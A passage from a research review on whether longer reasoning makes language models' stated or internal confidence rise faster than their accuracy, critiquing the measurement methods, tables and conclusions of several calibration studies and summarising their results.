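Confidence rises at every step, but it rises faster than accuracy only after the low budget. Comparing the lowest budget with the low one would show that reasoning reduces overconfidence by 3 points. Comparing the lowest with the highest would show that it adds 3 points, and comparing the low with the highest would show that it adds 6. All three results would be correct for the same model, so researchers should choose which budgets to compare before they see the results, and still publish the results for every budget.

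A drift of 3 points is also hard to detect. The usual 95% margin of error for an average is 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. A standard deviation of 0.5 for $d_i$ is a reasonable guess. If the larger budget turns 16% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, those changes alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.43, and changes in stated confidence add a little more. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,070 questions. With 45 questions, roughly the number of usable responses Hiremath and Hiremath had at each budget, the margin is about 15 points, so almost any plausible result would be compatible with no drift. Detecting a drift of 7 points, like the one among the football experts, would require about 200 questions.

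These figures apply only if the model answers the same questions at both budgets. With different questions at each budget, the choice of questions adds random error to both results, so researchers would need nearly twice as many questions per budget. Running each of 47 questions three times helps average out the randomness in the model's sampling, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only 47 questions.

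### What a calibration error can reveal

Many papers report accuracy and ECE but leave out mean confidence, so readers can't calculate the gap. They can still put limits on it. The confidence gap is the weighted sum of the differences in all the bins, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\text{gap}| = \left|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\right| \le \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

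This is why ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap. The two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove the same inequality without using bins in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE is also never larger than the average distance between an answer's confidence and its outcome. For the ten invented answers in the first section, that average distance is 0.42 and the ECE is 0.38.

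A reader can check a published table against the lower limit in a few seconds. These are the full figures for the mismatch noted earlier in Hiremath and Hiremath's results for two of Meta's Llama models.

| Model and budget | Reported gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, light | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heavy | 0.245 | 0.015 |
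| Llama-3.3-70B, no reasoning | 0.155 | 0.035 |

The ECE is too small in all five rows, by a factor of eleven in the first. Averaging over several runs can't explain this, because the inequality holds in each run and therefore for the averages. The table doesn't show which of the two columns is wrong, or whether both are.

When a table passes the check, the inequality can also bound the model's mean confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 68.7% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with an ECE of 0.082. Its mean confidence must then have been within 8.2 percentage points of its accuracy, between 60.5% and 76.9%.

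A change in ECE is a poor substitute for the drift, even apart from ECE's failure to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In a small sample, chance alone makes each bin's accuracy differ from its confidence, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. A formula in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) can be used to estimate the size of this effect. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 80% of the time, with its answers spread evenly over five bins, the expected ECE is about 0.11 with 45 answers and about 0.02 with 1,000. The gap has no such bias, because chance differences in the two directions cancel on average.

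*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) argues that errors in estimating ECE matter less when the goal is only to compare two ECEs. That is a reasonable defence if both conditions have a similar number of answers, similarly spread over the bins. It fails if one reasoning budget yields far fewer usable answers than the other, or if longer reasoning moves most answers into a single bin.

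### Three ways to vary the amount of reasoning

The most direct design is to set the reasoning budget, giving a model the same questions at several effort levels and comparing the results. Because the questions are identical, their difficulty can't explain a difference. But the experiment measures the effect of the setting, and settings differ in what they change. Mei and colleagues used OpenAI's low, medium and high levels for o3-mini, estimated how many tokens each level corresponded to, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet those numbers as budgets. Hiremath and Hiremath imposed their token limits only through instructions. Their light condition asked for two or three sentences of reasoning, and their heavy one asked the model to explore multiple approaches and check its work. An instruction to check one's work might well lower confidence regardless of how long the reasoning is, much as listing opposing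 reasons improved people's calibration. These studies should at least report how many tokens the model wrote at each level.

Another design, used by Yoon and colleagues, cuts one chain of thought at several points and forces an early answer at each. The text up to the earlier of two cuts is the same for both, so any change between them comes from the text added after it or from randomness in the forced answers. This design is better for finding which parts of a chain raise or lower confidence. It doesn't show the effect of a smaller budget, because the first 500 tokens of a 5,000-token chain aren't what a model would write with a 500-token budget. Confidence may also be low at a cut simply because the model is halfway through a calculation.

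Chains also vary in length. An average taken at 5,000 tokens covers only the questions the model was still working on at that point, which tend to be the hard ones, so accuracy can appear to fall along the chain even if no answer gets worse. Researchers can avoid this by cutting every chain at the same fractions of its length, or by carrying each finished answer forward to the later points.

The easiest design to run compares a model's long reasoning chains with its short ones, without manipulating their length. Zeng and colleagues did this on science questions and found that longer chains went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, while ECE stayed roughly flat up to 10,000 tokens. This doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy or confidence, because hard questions tend to draw out longer chains and could produce the whole pattern by themselves.

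*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing chain length with accuracy across questions can mislead. The study tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that reasoning models typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong, across model sizes and developers. It also ran two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort raised the scores on every dataset except PubMedQA and MedHALT-NOTA, yet these models' wrong answers still came with longer chains. The chain lengths alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that more reasoning causes mistakes. Warner and colleagues think that models reason for longer when a question is hard or when they lack the knowledge to answer it. The study didn't measure confidence, but comparing confidence with chain length across questions has the same flaw.

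*m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level views, provides direct evidence that harder items lead to longer reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer chains on the items that took people longer to solve, but two fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote about the same amount on every item. The resulting bias therefore differs from model to model, and no single correction will remove it.

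Comparing long and short chains on the same problem controls for difficulty. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models tried each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the wrong attempts were longer by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for the other. But it is still unclear whether the extra length causes the errors, since a model that takes a wrong turn may keep writing because it hasn't found a solution. Limits on length can add to the effect. One model in the *Medmarks* tests reached the cap of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its runs. A chain cut off at the cap has the maximum length and may contain no final answer.

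Chain length can still help identify wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used it to predict which answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were right, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 in eight models. The AUROCs were as high for models without reasoning training as for those with it. On other kinds of problem they fell by 0.08 to 0.22, as one would expect if length mostly reflects how hard a problem is compared with others of its kind.

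To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen the reasoning themselves. *U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the question and answer fixed and inserts extra reasoning that gives no grounds for being more or less certain. Any systematic change in measured uncertainty must then come from the added tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, some of the measures moved in opposite directions, which the paper attributes to differences in how they combine values across tokens. A token-based confidence measure can therefore show drift that comes only from how it is calculated.

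### What can still go wrong

Even when researchers set the budget and use the same questions, the measured drift can mislead, often because confidence has little room to rise. If confidence averages 95% at the low budget, it can rise by at most 5 points, while accuracy may have 30 points to gain. The drift will then be negative whenever accuracy rises by more than 5 points, however poorly the model judges its own answers. Mei and colleagues found most stated confidence between 85% and 100%, so this is normal for at least some models. If the gaps and accuracies that Hiremath and Hiremath report are correct, their smaller model's mean confidence was already about 95% without reasoning.

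Very high accuracy causes a similar problem. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate. If a model gets 97% of a test right, it can be overconfident by at most 3 points, so even a serious fault in its confidence would barely show. The most informative questions are those of medium difficulty on which the model gives varied confidence at the low budget.

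Dropping answers that lack a numerical confidence can make drift appear when there is none. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at a low and a high reasoning budget, with the same answers and the same confidence at both. On 80 questions it is 90% confident and gets 80% right. On the other 20 it is 50% confident and gets 30% right, but at the low budget it hedges in words instead of giving a number, so the researchers drop those answers. The measured gap between confidence and accuracy is then 10 points. At the high budget the model always gives a number, so the researchers measure a gap of 12 points over all 100 questions and report a drift of +2 points.

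In practice the losses can be much larger than that, and they can bias the result in either direction. Hiremath and Hiremath could use only 574 of 1,368 responses, and they warn that unsure answers may have dropped out more often and that long responses may have been easier to score. Mei and colleagues lost more answers as effort rose, particularly on science questions full of notation. Zeng and colleagues lost fewer than 1.5% to formatting, but on factual questions they scored only those a model attempted, so a model that attempts more may be scored on a harder set. Comparing only the questions that have usable answers at both budgets removes part of the problem. Researchers should also report how many questions they dropped at each budget, and how the model did on those questions when it did give a usable answer.

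Grading errors have a similar effect. Warner and colleagues noticed in early tests that their grader marked correct multiple-choice answers wrong because the models had ignored the required format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. They also found that some reference answers were poor. Marking a correct answer wrong lowers measured accuracy without changing confidence, so it looks like overconfidence. The share of such errors cancels out of the drift if it is the same at both budgets, but if it is 3 points higher at the high budget, it adds 3 points of drift, as much as the whole effect in the invented example.

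Some studies look only at the questions a model got wrong at every budget, as Mei and colleagues did in one analysis. Accuracy on those questions is zero by construction, so the gap and the ECE both equal mean confidence. Confidence can rise on these questions even when drift over all questions is zero, as it does for the calibrated reasoner who went from 60% to 90%. In one case out of sixteen, that reasoner chooses A both times when the right answer is B, and its confidence in that wrong answer rises by 30 points.

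What such an analysis leaves out is the right answers. Wenger and colleagues separate the two parts. Let $o$ be the mean confidence on wrong answers and $u$ the mean doubt, or one minus confidence, on right ones. Then

$$\text{gap} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

More reasoning can raise $o$ and still shrink the gap if it makes wrong answers rare enough. A user who receives one of the remaining wrong answers is worse off, because the model's confidence gives no hint of the error. That is a reason to report $o$ alongside the drift, but not in place of it.

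The choice of questions matters for models as it did for people. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that several of these studies use, includes a question only if at least one answer from GPT-4 was wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath wrote their 47 questions to trigger known mistakes. Such sets widen the gap and can also distort the drift. If researchers keep questions that a model failed at a low budget, some of those failures will have been bad luck, so accuracy will rise on a second attempt even without extra reasoning. That lowers the measured drift. Keeping questions that the model failed at a high budget raises it. The bias should be weaker when the questions come from another model's failures, but related models often make the same mistakes.

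Finally, a study may measure confidence in something other than the model's answer. Lacombe and colleagues took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate science panel, hid the confidence level that the panel's scientists had attached to each, and asked models to guess it as low, medium, high or very high. They use "confidence" to mean the average level a model guessed. A model that guesses "very high" where the scientists wrote "medium" has overrated the evidence for a claim about the climate, but it may be unsure of that guess, and the study didn't ask how sure it was. Their finding that overconfidence grows with the thinking budget is therefore about how settled the models think the science is, and we can't use it to calculate the drift as defined here.

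## What happens when a model is told to think longer?

Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". But accuracy and calibration both improved with effort when averaged over their question sets.

### Stated confidence on test questions

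Mei and colleagues ran the two models at low, medium and high effort on five question sets and averaged their results. The clearest improvement was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. From low to high effort, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 (taking the paper's percentages as percentage points). ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the models were overconfident nearly everywhere on the harder sets, so it should be close to the amount by which mean confidence exceeded accuracy. If so, mean confidence rose by about 5 points, about half as much as accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much.

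SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, gave the opposite result. Accuracy rose a little from low to high effort, and ECE rose by much more. If ECE is close to the gap between confidence and accuracy here too, confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy. Every model Mei and colleagues tested answered less than 40% of the questions correctly, so there was plenty of room for overconfidence to grow. We would also expect drift on this kind of question, based on the human studies.

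The abstract's broader claim rests partly on a chart that pools all five sets. With more effort, the models stated a confidence between 85% and 100% for a larger share of answers, and answers in some of these bands, such as 90% to 95%, were right less often. Calibration got worse within those bands, but that doesn't show that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew, because the bands hold different answers at each effort level and the models also got more questions right overall. The paper's discussion is more careful than its abstract. It says that calibration improved where accuracy improved, stayed flat on easy sets, and got worse where accuracy had stopped rising.

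Missing answers are a bigger concern for the GPQA result than for the SimpleQA result, because most of the answers lost at higher effort were to science questions. If the models would have got those questions wrong, part of the 10.8-point gain comes from leaving them out.

Hiremath and Hiremath also claim overconfidence in their title, but their figures contradict it more plainly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model without reasoning training, 47 trick questions with four instructions about how much to reason. The paper doesn't report mean confidence, but we can calculate it by adding the reported gap between confidence and accuracy to the reported accuracy.

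| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | +49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | +24.9 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | +33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | +24.5 points |

From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 27.8 points and confidence by 3.0, a drift of −24.8. The gap grew only between light and medium reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points while confidence rose by just 0.8. Ten of the eleven confident mistakes that the paper lists as its most damning came from the condition without reasoning.

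The paper's interpretation differs because it is based on the reported ECEs. These are highest under light reasoning, but the previous section showed that they are too small to be consistent with the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The gap under light reasoning was almost as small as under heavy reasoning and far smaller than with no reasoning.

The experiment isn't good evidence that reasoning corrects overconfidence, either. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and confidence started so close to 100% that the gap between confidence and accuracy could hardly have widened unless the model got worse at the questions.

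Some newer models leave even less room for stated confidence to rise. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they answered using tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. In the simpler of two conditions, 123 answers in that band had a mean stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. According to the paper, its scoring is unsettled, and a provisional rescoring found fewer wrong answers. The study didn't vary reasoning effort, but stated confidence in that band could have risen by at most 1.5 points.

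### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues also analyzed separately the questions that the models got wrong at all three effort levels. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the increases reflect only higher stated confidence. Mei and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reinforces a misguided line of thought, and they compare the models with the people who became more confident about syllogisms when they had more time.

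The comparison is loose because the psychologists counted all the syllogisms, including those that people got right, whereas Mei and colleagues left out every question that extra reasoning had helped with. Even the calibrated reasoner in the previous section grew surer of some wrong answers, so the 7 points don't show that o3-mini's confidence rose faster than its accuracy overall. The difference between the two models is more informative, since the questions were selected the same way for both.

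Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert-written questions. On the items that needed revision, GPT-5.2 at high effort originally scored 14.4%, with a calibration error of 63 points. After the corrections, it scored 52.5% and its calibration error fell to 28 points, so more than half of its apparent miscalibration on those items had come from flaws in the test.

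Mei and colleagues didn't use that exam, and their sets may have better answer keys. But faulty keys will always be overrepresented among questions that a good model never gets "right". If the key is wrong and longer reasoning makes the model surer of a correct answer, the analysis counts this as growing confidence in a mistake.

Models don't always become more confident in their wrong answers after working on a problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models how confident they were before and after they tried to solve a problem. On a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence was generally lower after the attempt. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less well calibrated after solving logic problems. The study compares some work with none, so it doesn't show what happens when a model that has already thought for a while thinks for longer. But its results make it unlikely that reasoning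 pushes confidence in the same direction on every task.

### Ranges instead of percentages

When Peterson and Pitz asked people for ranges, more information made them less overconfident. In several recent studies, language models also give ranges. The prompt sets a confidence level, say 90%, and the model gives a low and a high value that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The coverage is the share of ranges that do contain it. The confidence gap is the requested level minus the coverage, so the drift is the change in coverage with its sign reversed.

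This design avoids the ceiling effect that undermines many measurements of stated confidence, because a model can always widen or narrow its range, however confident it was at the lower reasoning effort.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. For each question, the models had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Four models were run at different levels of reasoning effort.

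| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High | Drift, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | +1.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | −7.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | −2.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% | −1.9 points |

All four models were overconfident at every effort level, by 12 to 27 points. Three were less overconfident at high effort, but with 1,000 questions the margin of error for such a change is about 3 points, so only Claude Opus 4.5's improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain. Opus 4.5 didn't improve by giving uselessly wide ranges, because its score on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and missed answers also improved.

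In the benchmark's main tests, models could search an archive of news articles before forecasting. If they could in these runs too, Claude Opus 4.5 may have read more at higher effort, and the improvement would then come from better evidence as well as more thought.

The same benchmark shows why it matters who sets the effort. When the models decided how many rounds of searching to do, coverage was about 86% for forecasts made after one round and 65% for those made after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think coverage was lower after five rounds because the models searched more on harder questions, and the results with effort set in advance support this explanation.

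Hobor, Brcic and colleagues found no such improvement in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026). They asked nine reasoning models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and requested an estimate with a 95% range for each. They ran most models at low, medium and high effort. The ranges contained the true number only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort, which is far worse than in the forecasting benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time.

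The prompt's wording may explain some of the measured overconfidence. The sample prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey statistic usually describes the error from surveying a limited number of people. This error is small in a large survey, so a model that interpreted the request that way would give a narrow range even if it had little idea of the true figure. Such a misunderstanding wouldn't hide a change between effort levels if it were the same at every level.

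Pooled over the nine models, coverage didn't change significantly with effort (p = 0.25), while the ranges became wider relative to the estimates (p = 0.001). If longer thinking had made the models more confident, the ranges should have narrowed. The widening may have been too small to improve coverage much. By Hobor and colleagues' own formula for correcting overconfidence, the ranges would typically have to be four to ten times as wide to reach 95% coverage (the paper gives two to five times, but it counts only one side of the range).

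A pooled result can also hide changes in opposite directions, and missing answers make the results for individual models hard to interpret here. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model reached its token limit before answering 88.8% of the questions, and the few it finished were probably easy. At high effort it answered them all. Its median errors of 5.9% at low effort and 24.2% at high effort are therefore not comparable. GPT-5.2 left a similar number of questions unanswered at each level, so its result is more trustworthy. Its median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, so a moderate amount of thinking improved its estimates considerably and more thinking added little.

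*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment on similar questions, also found little effect. It had models give full probability distributions for 178 statistics, such as average salaries or cholesterol levels. The prompt told models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. With 178 questions, the experiment could have missed a drift of several points, but probably not one as large as Oskamp's judges showed.

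### Does KalshiBench show that reasoning causes overconfidence?

Some claims about reasoning and overconfidence come from comparing different models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 at its extra-high effort setting had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. GPT-5.2 also used far more tokens. Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

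Each model ran at only one setting, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from everything else that differs between GPT-5.2 and Claude. Doing that would require running GPT-5.2 at low effort on the same questions.

The ECE of 0.395 also looks like the result of a scoring error. GPT-5.2 was prompted for the probability that the answer was "yes", so it should have given a number below 50 whenever it predicted "no". It predicted "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 once. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

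Nel's other tables support this reading. One gives GPT-5.2's accuracy as 33.7% for forecasts with at least 90% confidence, while another lists 27.7% of its forecasts above 90% as wrong. Both can be correct only if the first figure measures how often the event happened and the second measures how often the model was wrong.

Mean confidence in the chosen answer avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence and was right 65.3% of the time, a gap of 14.8 points. The gap was slightly larger for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 16.0 points, and much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, at 4.5. GPT-5.2 was still clearly overconfident on these questions, but it no longer stands out as the worst of the five models. Nel's case for blaming its long reasoning depended on it standing out.

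### Token probabilities

The clearest case of confidence rising faster than accuracy involves the model's internal probabilities rather than the confidence it states. *ThinkJev* (2026) measured how much probability three Qwen models assigned to their answers after different amounts of reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy stayed at 62.7% over the first 256 tokens, then rose to 68.9% at 512 tokens, 77.4% at 1,024, 81.4% at 2,048 and 82.7% when the model finished its reasoning.

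The study corrected the raw probabilities at each length with a single number called a temperature. Dividing a model's raw scores by a temperature above 1 makes its probabilities less extreme, and researchers choose the value that best fits the outcomes on a separate set of questions. A higher temperature means the raw probabilities needed more correction. For Qwen3.5-27B, the temperature rose from 1.61 without thinking to 4.07 after the full chain of thought. For the other two models, it rose from 1.61 to 3.78 and from 1.68 to 5.31.

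A simplified case shows roughly how large a confidence gap these temperatures imply. Suppose every question had two options and the model was equally confident each time. A temperature of 1.61 would turn a raw probability of about 70% into 62.7%, the accuracy without thinking. A temperature of 4.07 would turn a raw 99.8% into 82.7%, the accuracy with thinking. Confidence would then have risen by 30 points and accuracy by 20, a drift of +10. The true figure depends on the number of options and on how the probabilities vary between questions.

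So accuracy can rise by 20 points while confidence rises faster. This doesn't contradict the GPQA result, because token probabilities and stated confidence can change separately. The study measured every reasoning length within one chain of thought, so it compares earlier and later answers from a single run rather than answers from separate runs at different settings.

### How settled is the science?

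Lacombe and colleagues tested by far the widest range of thinking budgets, from 0 to 24,576 tokens on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the model's overconfidence on climate statements grew from +6% without thinking to +21.3% at 384 tokens. The model was guessing climate scientists' confidence labels, not rating its own answers, so the percentages show how far its average guess was above the scientists' labels.

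Accuracy on this task was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, a gain of ten statements out of 300. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, recovered slowly beyond 8,192 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The paper calls this slightly above the starting point, but the two figures are identical.

Lacombe and colleagues say that overconfidence grows with the token budget, but the bias figures they quote stop at 384 tokens, one sixty-fourth of the maximum. Those figures can't show whether the bias shrank again when accuracy recovered.

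They repeated the test with substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think, and it was 62.2% at the maximum budget. The bias grew from +15.6% to +35.6% by 320 tokens. The scale presumably runs from weak to strong evidence of harm. If so, the model increasingly rated the evidence as stronger than the agency's experts did. In a person, that would look more like alarm about cancer than overconfidence.

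A user who asks a model how strong the evidence is would want to know about these errors. They suggest that a few hundred tokens of thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash overrate the evidence for scientific claims.

### The results side by side

When models gave percentages or ranges, whether the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew or shrank depended mostly on whether extra thinking improved the answers. The gap shrank on science questions, trick questions and Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts, where thinking longer helped, and grew on obscure facts, where it helped little. This is partly because confidence started so high that it had little room to rise, so gains in accuracy would narrow the gap.

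In the table, a negative drift means that overconfidence shrank. For studies that asked for ranges, the table reports coverage instead of accuracy. Changes are measured from the lowest effort to the highest unless otherwise noted.

| Task and model | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Mei and colleagues) | +10.8 points | About +5 points, inferred from ECE | Negative |
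| SimpleQA, same models (Mei and colleagues) | Small rise | Larger rise, inferred from ECE | Positive |
| Questions wrong at every level, same models (Mei and colleagues) | Zero by construction | +7 points for o3-mini, +2 for Claude | Positive, but only on selected questions |
| Trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B (Hiremath and Hiremath) | +27.8 points | +3.0 points | Negative |
| Forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5 (Qin and Andriushchenko) | Coverage +7.2 points | Fixed at 90% | Negative |
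| Forecasts, three other models (Qin and Andriushchenko) | Coverage −1.1 to +2.7 points | Fixed at 90% | Too small to tell |
| Population statistics, nine models (Hobor and colleagues) | No significant change in coverage | Fixed at 95% | None detected |
| Population statistics, o4-mini (Renda and colleagues) | No consequential change | No consequential change | None detected |
| Answer probabilities, Qwen3.5-27B (*ThinkJev*) | +20.0 points | Larger rise in token probabilities | Positive |
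| Climate labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Lacombe and colleagues) | −6.0 points at 768 tokens, none at the maximum | Not measured | Unknown |

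## Does confidence become more or less accurate as a chain of thought unfolds?

The best evidence that reasoning doesn't inflate confidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who tracked models' stated confidence through their chains of thought. On factual questions, where reasoning adds little to accuracy, reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as the chain went on, apparently because it fell. Oskamp's judges also gained little accuracy, but their confidence rose.

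### Models with and without long reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with models from the same families that had not been trained to reason. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four contain hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and other subjects. Every model wrote out some reasoning and chose one of ten confidence bands, but only the reasoning models tended to explore alternatives and backtrack. By the paper's count, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

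The paper's tables don't quite support that count. The rows for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to the third decimal on every measure and every question set. Two models wouldn't produce that by chance, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other, and six of the 36 comparisons use the wrong numbers. The tables also contain an exception that the paper doesn't count. On one mathematics set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for its counterpart without reasoning training. Dropping the six comparisons and counting the exception gives 26 of 30, although the abstract that Yoon and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference still gives 33 of 36.

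The main finding holds after this correction. The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all 30 comparisons, and higher accuracy doesn't explain all of them. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill was right 49.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.195, and its counterpart was right 51.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.297. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely at this accuracy, their mean confidence was about 69% and 81% respectively, so the reasoning model was much less confident but only slightly less accurate.

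These pairs differ in training as well as in how they reason. Qwen3 avoids that problem because the same model can run with or without thinking. Its main result is unusable because of the copied row, but Yoon and colleagues also had models choose a verbal label with no number attached. In that version, Qwen3's accuracy on NonambigQA was 51.0% without thinking and 51.6% with it, while its ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.246.

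### Stopping the chain at every tenth

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens. They then appended text that ended the reasoning and made the model give an answer and a confidence band. They used only the two factual sets, on which accuracy stays fairly stable wherever the chain stops.

The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain of thought, and the trend was statistically significant for nearly every model and measure, with Qwen3's ECE the main exception. If the models had treated their own earlier guesses as support, as people seem to, they should have become more overconfident instead. The models without reasoning training mostly showed no reliable trend, and where there was one, calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

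A reasoning model rarely has to answer with an empty chain, so its confidence at 0% of the chain may be unusually inaccurate. That can't explain the whole result, because the improvement continued after the chain had started.

*ThinkJev* also cut single chains at several points, and it found that overconfidence grew as the chain unfolded. But it used different models and questions, and it measured token probabilities, which can be close to 1 even when the model's stated confidence is only "likely".

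*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a variant of the method in which the model, instead of being forced to answer early, estimates the probability that its reasoning so far will lead to a correct answer. This suits mathematics better, since a model halfway through a sound calculation can be confident in its method before it has an answer. But the estimate is a forecast of a later result, so we can't compare it directly with confidence in a forced early answer.

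### Taking out the second thoughts

To find out which parts of R1-Distill's chains mattered, Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite each chain in two ways. One version removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed every detour, second thought and rejected alternative, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. R1-Distill then answered from the edited text.

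These are the results on NonambigQA. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives mean confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

| What R1-Distill answered from | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 45.7% | 0.359 | 82% |
| Its own chain | 49.4% | 0.187 | 68% |
| The chain without hedging phrases | 50.0% | 0.262 | 76% |
| The chain without detours | 50.0% | 0.341 | 84% |

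With its own chain of thought, the model was about 4 points more accurate and about 13 points less confident than with no chain, a drift of −17 (the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy). Removing the detours, so that the chain only argued for its answer, raised confidence by about 16 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. This made the model about as overconfident as it was with no chain.

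On TriviaQA, the paper compares an ECE of 0.161 for chains without detours with 0.042 for the original chains. This slightly overstates the difference, because the original chains also included a final passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, and the edited ones didn't. Removing only that passage raised the ECE to 0.063, which is the fairer baseline. Thinking explicitly about confidence therefore did much less for calibration than thinking about alternatives.

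The edit doesn't isolate the value of weighing alternatives, though, because it also shortened the chains and probably removed many hedges along with the detours. Without the hedges, the model was more overconfident but better at ranking its answers, with AUROC rising from 0.718 to 0.784 on NonambigQA. On TriviaQA it gave almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. So some of the calibration gain seems to come from the tone of the chain, which lowers the stated confidence without helping the model tell good answers from bad ones.

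Even a careful human reader would be more confident after reading an argument with the objections deleted. The experiment shows that R1-Distill's confidence responds to the doubts in its own chain, whereas the people in Koriat's experiments mostly ignored the opposing reasons they had written down.

Yoon and colleagues also got models without reasoning training to imitate this style by showing them three of R1-Distill's chains as examples. All three models they tried became better calibrated on both factual sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on NonambigQA falling from 0.338 to 0.126. The examples demonstrated tone as well as method, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from hedging.

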